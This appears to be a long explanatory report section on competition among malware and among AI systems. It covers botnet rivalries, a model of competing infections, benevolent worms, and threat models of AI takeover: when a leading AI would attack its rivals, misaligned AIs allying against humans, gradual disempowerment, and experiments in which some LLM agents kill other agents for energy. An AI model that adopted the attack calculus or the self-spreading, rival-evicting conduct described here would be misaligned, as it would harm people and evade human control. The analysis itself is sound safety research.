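In 2019 the security company Intezer described such a fight between two groups, Pacha and Rocke. Pacha's software carried a list of rival miners to shut down, and it blocked infected servers from contacting addresses Rocke used. Rocke's software also removed rival miners, along with security tools that cloud companies had installed. Later groups such as Kinsing and TeamTNT deleted competitors too, and TeamTNT also copied the owners' cloud passwords. Whichever group won, the servers' owners had slow machines and large computing bills.

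### A model of two programs and one pool of machines

Suppose that two programs, A and B, can infect the same machines. Let a and b be the shares of all machines that they hold, and let v be the share that is vulnerable, including the machines already infected. Then

da/dt = αa(v − a − b) − ra − eab

db/dt = βb(v − a − b) − rb + eab.

The first term in each line represents infection. If every machine were vulnerable and free, one copy of A would infect α machines per day and one copy of B would infect β. The second term represents cleaning, with owners clearing a share r of infected machines each day. The last term represents eviction, in which B takes machines from A at a rate set by e. A cleaned machine can catch either program again unless somebody patches it, and patching lowers v.

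In this example, every machine is vulnerable (v = 1), α = 1, β = 0.8 and r = 0.2, so an infection lasts five days on average. A spreads alone until it occupies 80 percent of the machines. If B then arrives but cannot evict A, only 20 percent of the machines are free for B to infect. Each copy of B infects 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 machines a day, but owners remove each copy at a rate of 0.2 a day, so B dies out.

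If B evicts A, with e = 0.5, each copy of B gains another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 machines a day, so B grows rapidly and levels off at 75 percent. By then, each copy of A infects 0.25 machines a day but loses 0.2 to cleaning and 0.375 to eviction, so A disappears. The total share of infected machines falls from 80 percent to 75.

Patching does far more. If owners patch 85 percent of machines, v falls to 0.15, so each copy of A can infect at most 0.15 machines a day and each copy of B at most 0.12. Owners still clean 0.2 of infected machines a day, so both programs die out.

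| Situation | Vulnerable machines | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 80% | – |
| B arrives, cannot evict A | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| B arrives, evicts A | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| B evicts A, half the machines patched | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| B evicts A, 85% of machines patched | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Owners could also win by cleaning devices faster, but Mirai doubled about every 75 minutes at first. To stop that growth by restarting devices, owners would have had to restart them within about 1.8 hours of infection, on average.

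Research on competing epidemics supports the basic result. When two infections fully block each other, the stronger one wipes out the weaker, according to a review, *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019). *Virus Propagation in Multiple Profile Networks* (2015) compares this to the ecological principle that two species that depend on exactly the same resources cannot stably coexist. The outcome can differ when the competitors spread by different routes. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) finds conditions in which both survive, and *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (Ye, 2021) describes networks in which either can win, depending on how many machines each holds at the start.

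Real botnets seem to have moved towards coexistence. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, another botnet built on Mirai's code, for more than eight months. Only 0.8 percent of their internet addresses overlapped. Hajime used 10 ways of breaking in and Mozi used 15. They shared only four, although all the methods had been public for years. Böck and colleagues suspect that the operators were avoiding competition. If so, rivalry had pushed the two botnets onto different devices, where neither operator had reason to remove the other's program.

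The model leaves out everything a program does to a machine besides holding it, including the traffic that made Welchia so harmful. It also treats a destroyed device the same as a patched one, because neither can be infected, so BrickerBot would count as a success by this measure.

### Attempts to design a better benevolent worm

Researchers kept working on the idea after Welchia. In *Encounter-based worms*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007) modelled a network of mobile devices that connect only when near each other, where a "predator" worm removes a malicious "prey" worm and patches the device. Releasing the predator early helped, as did having many devices already immune. Their six measures of success cover the prey's infections and the time taken to secure the devices, but not the load the predator puts on the network.

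Yamaguchi (2020), in *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets*, simulated a version of Hajime modified to have a limited lifespan and to take over devices that Mirai already held. A worm that was good at taking over such devices worked regardless of its lifespan. In a later simulation, *Botnet Defense System*, benevolent programs that were infectious enough wiped out the malicious ones and then withdrew to less than 1 percent of devices.

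That condition is hard to meet. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) proposes that manufacturers run a "white" Mirai to protect devices they have sold, but it acknowledges that Mirai may infect a device first and block other programs from getting in. The defender's program would then have to search for devices as fast as the criminals' program and be at least as good at breaking in. Anyone who captured a copy could use it for other purposes, and it would still enter machines without their owners' consent. Limiting the program's lifespan does limit how long a mistake can last, which is an improvement on Hajime.

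### Programs that a language model evolves to fight

In all four historical cases, people wrote the new versions. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to write them instead. The programs competed in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer. The computer runs one instruction from each program in turn. A program can kill another by writing an invalid instruction where its rival is about to run, and the last one running wins.

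The researchers began with one program. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then wrote and altered others, and a selection procedure kept the best performers while preserving a variety of behaviours. The best program from each round joined the opponents that programs in the next round had to face. At every step of a battle, the surviving programs shared a fixed number of points, so a program scored more by staying alive and killing the others.

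After a single round against one opponent, the evolved programs were narrow specialists. Together they beat or tied with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each did so against only about 28 percent on average. Over many rounds, as opponents accumulated, the programs got better against human-written programs they had not faced before. One of the strongest beat about 80 percent of them. Programs from the 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike while their code stayed different, although this effect was weak and visible only across many runs.

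Even a small language model from 2025 can drive an arms race that produces programs that are good all-round fighters. The experiment provides no evidence that such a race would help a computer's owner, because the simulated computer had no owner, no useful work to do, and nobody to repair it. Selection also took place outside the battles. The programs could overwrite their own code as they ran, but they did not plan their next version.

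### Where lasting relief came from

An intruder that removes its competitors gets the whole machine. It gains nothing by then removing itself or by fixing the machine in a way that would let the owner keep it out, so owners gained little from these fights. Trend Micro's *Worm War* says of the botnets that users lose control of their devices whichever criminal wins. The vigilantes were a partial exception, because a camera under Hajime's control was at least not attacking anyone, though this lasted only until the camera restarted or Hajime's author chose otherwise.

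Mirai's decline had more to do with network operators. The botnet shrank quickly from its peak of 600,000 devices after November 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the best explanation is that Deutsche Telekom patched its routers. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 38,589, or 98.5 percent. The researchers did not observe what the company did, but such a large drop on one network suggests that it intervened.

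Arrests helped for a different reason, which is that an operator in custody cannot start new infections. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen analysed 300 million attempts to break into 7,500 decoy devices and found that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept starting new infections. In February 2017, police arrested the suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack. Jaschan's arrest likewise ended his work on new versions of Netsky, but copies already in circulation kept spreading.

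None of this solved the problem for good. Microsoft's removal tool for Blaster reached millions of computers in January 2004, but the worm's activity hardly changed. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, attackers still exploit factory-set passwords nearly ten years after Mirai's code became public. The US law that followed Mirai in 2020 covers devices the government buys.

### How far the comparison extends to AI agents

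Ordinary malware needs very little computing power. Most Mirai devices scanned the internet at an estimated rate of less than 250 bytes a second, so they could do it for months without slowing down noticeably. An agent that runs its own language model needs far more computing power. This helps owners, because fewer machines are worth taking over and heavy use of a chip is easier to notice than a camera scanning the internet. It also gives agents more reason to evict each other than Mirai had, since two large models may not fit in one chip's memory. The miners are a better precedent than Mirai for this kind of competition, and the owners of those servers paid for the computing whichever side won.

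A second difference is that ordinary malware does not redesign itself. Hajime's author had to read about the worm's bugs in the researchers' report before fixing them. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested in 2026 read security notices and worked out new attacks by itself. This ability mostly hurts the machines' owners. In the model, patching 85 percent of machines eliminated both programs, assuming patched machines were safe. If B could find another way into half of the patched machines, 57.5 percent of all machines would still be vulnerable. Patching would then cut B's share by more than half, to 32.5 percent of all machines, but would not eliminate it.

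Redesign would also disturb the kind of separation that Böck and colleagues found. Hajime and Mozi stayed apart because each used a fixed set of break-in methods. Agents that could learn each other's methods would meet on the same machines more often and evict each other more. An agent that rewrote itself might even create its own competitors, as happened when other people changed Mirai's code. But more fighting would not necessarily leave fewer machines infected. In the model, a complete victory for B lowered the total by only five percentage points.

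Finally, ordinary malware has human authors, who can be arrested, lose interest or retire, as BrickerBot's author did. A self-sustaining agent could start new infections without an operator, so an arrest would achieve much less. This is the most worrying of the three differences, but self-sustaining agents were still only a forecast in late 2026. Until they exist, police can look for whoever is paying for a rogue agent's computing power.

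## The view that rivalry and defensive agents protect people

People who expect rivalry to protect humanity have in mind a contest in which some of the strongest AI systems work for people, and any attacker has to get past those systems as well as its other rivals. By contrast, the worms and botnets that fought over household cameras did little for the cameras' owners, because none of the programs worked for them.

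### Why many systems may be safer than one

*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, supposes that each new superintelligent AI system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it is aligned. If a large number of systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer in the second case, with some of the systems on their side.

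This advantage depends on the systems' chances of being aligned being independent. If ten systems each have an independent 10 percent chance, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is aligned, and with twenty systems the chance is 88 percent. But AI companies use similar methods and data, as the researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the online discussion of AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). If a flaw in those methods makes one company's system misaligned, it will probably do the same to the others. In the extreme case, where either all the systems are aligned or none is, the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10 percent however many there are.

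An aligned minority could have more influence than its size suggests. Suppose two groups of AI systems, hostile to each other, each hold 45 percent of the world's power, and an aligned group and the people it serves hold the other 10 percent. Neither large group has a majority, so each needs the small group's help to beat the other, and the small group can ask for protection in return. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare this to the way small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

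An AI system might protect people even if it isn't aligned. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that a system might block a rival's attempt to exterminate people simply because the rival would gain more from it than the system itself would.

The main drawback of having many systems is that they might fight, and people could die as bystanders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if long wars were likely enough, people might be safer taking the risk of a single system. They call their preference for many systems tentative.

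### Whether a world of many systems would last

Having many systems would protect people only briefly if one of them soon disabled the rest. *The Polarity Problem* mostly models how that could happen. In the simplest model, the first system to become powerful enough attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to have a defence ready in time. An attack permanently disables a rival unless the rival has finished its defence, which stops every attack.

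Three lengths of time determine the outcome. Let A be the time the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack, D the time the second system needs to build its defence, and L the time by which the second system lags behind. The leader ends up ruling alone if

A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the second system survives as long as it is less than 27 days behind. If the attack takes only 6 days, the second system has to be less than 3 days behind.

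This result is discouraging for people who want a world of many systems, because the defender has to make up for its late start. For example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that someone who is fairly sure the lag will last months, while attack and defence will each take days, should put the chance of rule by one system at 92 percent or more. They also think attackers have the advantage in computer security when both sides invest little, since an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Heavy investment may reverse this, because a defender can eventually find nearly all the weaknesses.

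A world of many systems is therefore more likely to last if attacks are slow or rivals are close in capability. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed ones in spring 2026. In this model, a defender relying on an open-weight system would survive only if an attack took more than four months. Kokotajlo fears that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned leader would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replied that a takeover would depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month delay seems fine. They disagree mainly about how long an attack would take. An attack through computer networks might take days, but one that required building factories first would take far longer.

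A leader that could attack might still decide against it. Let W be the value it places on winning, N the value of leaving its rivals alone, and F the value of attacking and failing. If p is its chance of success, attacking pays only when

p > (N − F)/(W − F).

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and leaving its rivals alone is worth 60. If failure would also leave it with 60, any chance of success is enough to justify attacking. If failure would leave it with 50, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs a chance above 60 percent. Retaliation and the loss of trade make failure worse for the leader, so they raise the chance of success it needs.

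More rivals also make attacking less attractive, because the leader has to defeat all of them to rule alone. With a 90 percent chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five is 59 percent, just below the 60 percent it needs in the example. This again assumes that the outcomes are independent. If all five rivals relied on the same flawed software, one attack could work against all of them. A system that does not know whether it is the leader also has reason to hold back, because a stronger rival might strike while the system prepares its own attack.

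Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend increasing what attackers lose when an attack fails, keeping AI systems uncertain about their rivals' strength, and repairing weaknesses automatically. They are less sure about building more systems, because more projects would shorten the lag between rivals but also make it harder to find and disable a dangerous system.

### Keeping a share by copying rivals

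Aligned AI systems might not have to defeat their rivals if they could keep up with them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described what this would require. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources would need a comparable strategy that gained them about as much influence. That influence would also have to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that they could use it for whatever they later decide they want.

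The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" it. An extra move never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible.

Suppose aligned systems and the people they serve start with 90 percent of the world's resources, and a misaligned rival has the other 10 percent. The rival finds a way to double its holdings in a year by building solar-powered data centres. If the aligned systems do the same, the split remains 90 to 10. The rival gets richer but does not gain control over most of the world. If it could grow faster than the aligned systems, however, their share would shrink.

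Christiano presented this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and it depends on several conditions. People have to be able to build aligned systems that are as capable as misaligned ones. That may be difficult, because it is easier to train an AI to pursue a goal that is easy to check, such as profit, than one that people struggle to define. Aligned systems also have to be free to copy what works, although the law may forbid some of it. Finally, people have to use the aligned systems, and Christiano worries that they will instead hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

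Copying a rival's strategy also works best when one side's loss is the other's gain, as in the board game Hex. Suppose a misaligned system threatens to release a deadly virus unless it gets half of the world's resources. The aligned systems could make the same threat, but carrying it out would kill the people they are supposed to protect. They might therefore have to give in, even if they held 90 percent of the resources.

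In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an aligned system that defers to people will also go along with their mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that people would not need to approve every step. They could ask the system to gain flexible influence and make sure that people stayed in control of it. In his plan, the system would learn from an even smarter AI how useful different resources are, and that AI would know whatever the unaligned systems knew. This deals with the competitive disadvantage, but people would have to trust the smarter AI's judgment on matters they could not check.

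### Why rivals might bargain instead of fighting

War usually destroys some of what both sides want, which gives them a reason to make a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard model from political science to conflict between AI and humanity. Two sides, A and B, are dividing resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect 1 − d, so peace leaves them an extra d to divide.

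If two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake, each expects to get 40 percent by fighting. Both should prefer any deal that gives each of them more than that. A weaker side can also get a share through a deal. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects 24 percent from a war and its opponent expects 56 percent, so both would do better if the weaker side took, say, 30 percent in peace and its opponent took the rest.

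Bargaining can fail when the two sides have poor information about each other. If both think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from a war, and no deal can give both that much. They can still agree if they are only slightly overconfident. If both put their chances at 60 percent, each expects 0.48, and a deal can give both that much.

Goldstein expects AI and humanity to disagree seriously about who would win a conflict between them, because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could win. Both sides could also gain from bluffing.

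A shift in power can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on how likely each is to win a war. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 1 unit a year for four years. A war would destroy 20 percent of each year's resources, and the winner would get the rest. Each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning in the first year, but from the second year on, the rising side would have an 80 percent chance.

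| Outcome over four years | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year (expected) | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Peace, with the rising side free to change the terms later | at most 1.48 | at least 2.52 |
| Peace, with a binding promise of 45 percent a year to the declining side | 1.80 | 2.20 |

Without a binding promise, the declining side can get at most all of the first year's resources. After that, the rising side only has to offer what the declining side could expect from fighting, which is 0.16 a year. The declining side therefore does better by attacking at once, even though both sides would prefer the binding deal to a war. Goldstein thinks AI could cause unusually large and sudden shifts in power, particularly if AI systems improve themselves.

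Goldstein concludes that the model gives no strong reason to expect peace between AI and humanity. Rival AI systems might be better able to keep peace with each other, since two systems of similar design could estimate each other's abilities more accurately and might improve at similar rates. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the systems could trust each other, because the leading system would still gain by attacking later, even after accepting concessions.

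Some of Goldstein's remedies would help in either case. Better tests of AI abilities would reduce disagreement about who would win a war, and limits on how fast AI improves would make power shifts smaller. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they could profit from trade and would lose that profit if they fought.

### Defensive acceleration

Defenders working for people have practical advantages over a rogue agent. They can buy chips openly, disconnect an infected machine and restore it from a clean backup. They can also repair millions of devices through the manufacturer's update system. Mirai probably declined more because Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers than because of any rival worm. The law limits what defenders may do, but it also lets them work openly with device owners' help.

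Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants society to build on such advantages. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that the two aims belong together because easy attack leads to constant conflict until a strong protector takes over, while easy defence lets many independent groups survive. Safety then does not depend, in his view, on whether "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

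*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applied this idea to a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published that April. In one version, a dominant AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors in buildings.

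Buterin estimates that better air could reduce the spread of a disease fourfold, rapid warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. If these effects multiply, together they reduce the spread 18-fold. A patient who would otherwise have infected 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out.

Such defences could help even if they were imperfect. Buterin argues that a powerful AI might not attack if it thought the attack would probably fail in part. The bargaining model supports this, even if people had no chance of winning. An AI that expected a war to destroy 20 percent of what it wanted should be willing to give up any smaller share to avoid the war. This protection would disappear if people could no longer do any damage.

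Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because a hostile AI could take control of a top-down system for hunting threats, whereas a defence such as an air filter is hard to turn into a weapon. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible, and that the right method depends on the threat.

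Buterin's plan works only if the hostile AI cannot disable every defence at once, does not control the local forces responsible for physical security, and has not persuaded people to stop defending themselves. He says defence is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead, and acknowledges that his arguments are stronger if AI develops slowly. When he wrote in July 2025, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which leaves less time to install filters and sensors.

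Some of Buterin's proposals would give owners and governments more control over hardware. In *d/acc*, he suggests making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give people a reason to secure neglected devices, where a rogue agent could survive longest, but the owner of a cheap television box probably couldn't pay for the damage.

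He also suggests building industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their continued use every week. In an emergency, withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Consumer devices would keep running, but a rogue agent would get little computing power from them. But the shutdown would also stop most defensive agents.

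The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised technology, supports a similar approach to computer security. One system it treats as a model is seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs isolated from each other. Each program can use only the memory and functions it has explicit permission for, so an attacker who breaks into one program does not automatically gain control of the rest. Mathematical proofs show that the isolation works as designed. The institute also wants bug bounties for AI systems that find software flaws, and wants the US National Security Agency to tell companies about flaws the agency has discovered or bought.

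Such work receives only small sums. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Foresight Institute's programme for secure AI and brain-related technology offers $3 million to $5 million a year, and the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubts that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI, because society seldom builds defences before it needs them. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

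### Whether a balance among AI systems would include people

A balance of power protects the parties that belong to it, and people might not be among them. In 1884 and 1885, European powers met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part. In 1900, eight rival powers sent troops to put down the Boxer uprising in China. Despite their rivalry, these empires cooperated against outsiders. Rivalry sometimes made conquest faster, because each empire feared that another would take any land it left unclaimed.

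AI systems might treat people the same way. In the example with two large groups and one small one, the large groups could stop fighting and divide the small group's 10 percent between them. Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the discussion of Buterin's essay, thinks that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would probably do something like this. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that people might be unable to join such deals because they could not predict how the AI systems would reason.

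The best reply is that people would remain part of the balance of power as long as the other parties needed something people had, or as long as enough AI systems were aligned. Colonial history offers some support for the first condition. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, had considerable bargaining power while Britain and France both wanted its help in North America. It lost much of that power after France gave up its mainland territories there in 1763. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France found it useful to have a country between their colonies, although it had to give up land to both.

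People currently own the data centres, power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on. One participant in the discussion suggested that a misaligned AI might therefore prefer to ally with people rather than with other AI systems. If people helped it defeat two rivals, it might keep 80 percent of all future resources and leave people the rest, whereas a deal among the three AI systems would give it only a third. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce the deal, and that the AI could tamper with any tool it gave them for checking whether it meant to comply. Exchanging help and resources in small steps could limit what either side lost if the other cheated, but the AI would have less reason to continue once it could run the power stations and factories without people.

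Aligned systems would have a more lasting reason to protect people, because their protection would not depend on getting anything in return. They would need enough power to deter attacks on people, though not most of the world's power. Kokotajlo doubts that any company will have such a system in time, because he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson is more hopeful about a world in which just one company succeeds at alignment, and sees this as a reason not to merge all the leading AI companies into a single project.

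## The view that competition itself pushes people aside

Some researchers think that people could lose control of the world without any alliance or attack by AI systems, because companies and governments that rely on AI would keep outperforming those that rely on people. This may be harder to notice than an alliance would be. For example, a haulage company that lets AI agents set its prices, plan its routes and choose its suppliers may be cheaper and faster than a rival whose managers approve every decision. The rival then has to copy it or lose customers. Nobody has broken a law, and the customers are better off, but people make fewer of the decisions than before.

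### Selection among AI agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) treats this process as a form of evolution. Natural selection can act on any population, even one without genes or living members, that meets three conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members differ from one another (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some kinds spread faster than others (unequal success). AI agents arguably meet all three already. Companies give them different models and instructions, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers adopt some agents far more widely than others.

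Hendrycks expects the agents that spread fastest to have traits that are bad for people. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another only tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent will tend to earn more because it has all the first agent's options and some extra ones. An agent that is easy to switch off is also less likely to be running a year later than one so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be expensive.

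Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help an agent spread at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without wanting to survive. One that takes over somebody's job often counts as selfish, even if it is doing exactly what its owner asked.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes control. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models picked up abilities that their developers had not planned. At each step, developers accepted less understanding of their systems in return for better performance. This history is good evidence that people will give up some control to stay competitive, but much weaker evidence that the resulting systems will work against them.

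### How quickly a small advantage adds up

The replicator equation, a standard tool in evolutionary theory, describes how fast one kind of agent displaces another. Let x be the share of all resources that one kind of agent holds, let g be the rate at which its holdings grow, and let ḡ be the average growth rate of everyone's holdings, weighted by how much each holds. Then

dx/dt = x(g − ḡ).

A kind of agent gains share whenever it grows faster than the average, and loses share whenever it grows more slowly.

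Suppose a new kind of agent starts with 1 percent of all resources, and the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's grows by 10 percent each month. The others start with 99 times as much, so the new agents catch up after n months, where 1.1ⁿ = 99. This takes about 48 months.

| Months | Share held by the faster-growing agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 36 | 24% |
| 48 | just under 50% |
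| 60 | 75% |
| 72 | 91% |

Everyone else can get richer while this happens, and most of them would probably experience it as a boom. If their holdings grow 2 percent a month, they have 2.6 times as much after four years, even though their share of the total has fallen from 99 percent to about half.

The size of the advantage matters far more than the starting share. With an advantage of 1 percent a month instead of 10, the faster agents need more than 38 years to hold half of all resources. If they keep the 10 percent advantage but start with 0.1 percent of resources instead of 1 percent, they reach half only two years later.

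The example assumes that the advantage lasts, which is doubtful. A company that is losing customers to a rival's agents can often buy the same agents, which would save the company but not the jobs of the people it replaces. An agent's successors may also fail to inherit its advantage. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their designers. In this model, success need not increase over time and can even fall towards zero. But Harris proves that it rises to the highest reachable level if success has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing an exact copy that goes on copying itself unchanged. The second condition seems realistic because software is easy to copy exactly.

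### Production that no longer serves people

Competition can also produce the same result whichever company or AI system takes each step. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, illustrates this with a story about software that helps managers run companies. The software works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another, because they close deals faster than people can. They eventually form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without supplies from anyone outside it.

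For a long time, people have little to complain about because the companies sell them cheap goods and pay generous settlements to the workers they replace. This makes it hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which machines need.

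Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries fall behind. Both versions end the same way as the original, which Critch compares to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than one person's.

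This suggests two kinds of remedy. One is to give each AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to weaken the pressure to produce, or to change the rules so that companies gain more by cooperating. Critch considers both valuable and says fixing or shutting down individual AI systems would not be enough.

Critch's story doesn't explain why the companies' owners would lose. An aligned company could automate just as fully, trade with the same partners and pass its profits to its shareholders, much as Christiano's strategy-stealing argument suggests. For the story to end as it does, either aligned companies would have to be slower or more expensive than the others, or shareholders would have to lose control of companies they still owned on paper. In the story, training shaped the companies' real objectives to reward productive business practices. This makes those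 objectives opaque, so the boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They think these systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to do the work. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials cannot ignore them completely.

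Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, for example, supply a cup of coffee mostly because they want to earn a living, and customers can pay for it mostly because they also have jobs. If AI did nearly all the work, people would no longer earn the wages that let them shape what the economy produces.

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, US workers had received around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of the economy. Both shares should fall if AI replaces workers on a large scale and governments do not redistribute the profits. A fall would not prove the argument, though, because workers' share can change for many other reasons.

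Several pressures would push companies to replace people with AI. They can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes AI more necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people stay well off but make a shrinking share of the decisions, as in the growth example. In the second, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The second is much worse, and the first does not automatically lead to it.

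Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop the process even once they noticed it, because companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them more profit and influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who had lost their incomes might strike or elect a government that closed data centres. But a strike only works while employers need the strikers, so people would have to react early, when most of them were still doing well.

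### How lawful owners compete for chips, electricity and influence

This race can happen without rogue agents, because companies are already competing through ordinary contracts for the resources that AI needs. A company that wants to sell AI labour next year has to reserve chips and data-centre space before it knows how many customers it will have. It may lose customers to a rival that reserved more. But if it reserves a lot, it has to sell enough AI labour to pay for that capacity, which gives it a strong reason to persuade other companies to automate.

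Competition for electricity moves more slowly. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 percent. If their use kept growing faster than everyone else's by the same margin, data centres would reach half of the total around 2060. This illustrates how such growth compounds, but it is a poor forecast because the trend is unlikely to last for decades, and power stations and grids take years to build. Households that share a crowded local grid with data centres could face higher bills long before 2060.

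Companies and governments also compete for influence over voters and officials, and AI can help them. An organisation that can afford AI agents to talk to millions of voters could do work that used to require many volunteers.

In another version of Critch's story, automated organisations run anonymous news sites and choose which true stories to publish. The coverage makes companies more willing to do business with the organisations and gives the public a favourable view of the new economy. The story is fictional, so it does not show how well such hidden influence would work.

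Opponents can answer an open campaign with one of their own. If both sides use equally good AI, their efforts may largely cancel out, but each side still has to pay for the computing power. People who cannot afford it would have less influence.

### Experiments with agents that share scarce resources

Experiments can test how AI agents behave when resources are scarce, which is a smaller part of the argument. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a well-known model from the 1990s. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent died when it ran out. Agents could collect energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions included these rules but no goal.

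In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83.3 percent of trials. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50 percent.

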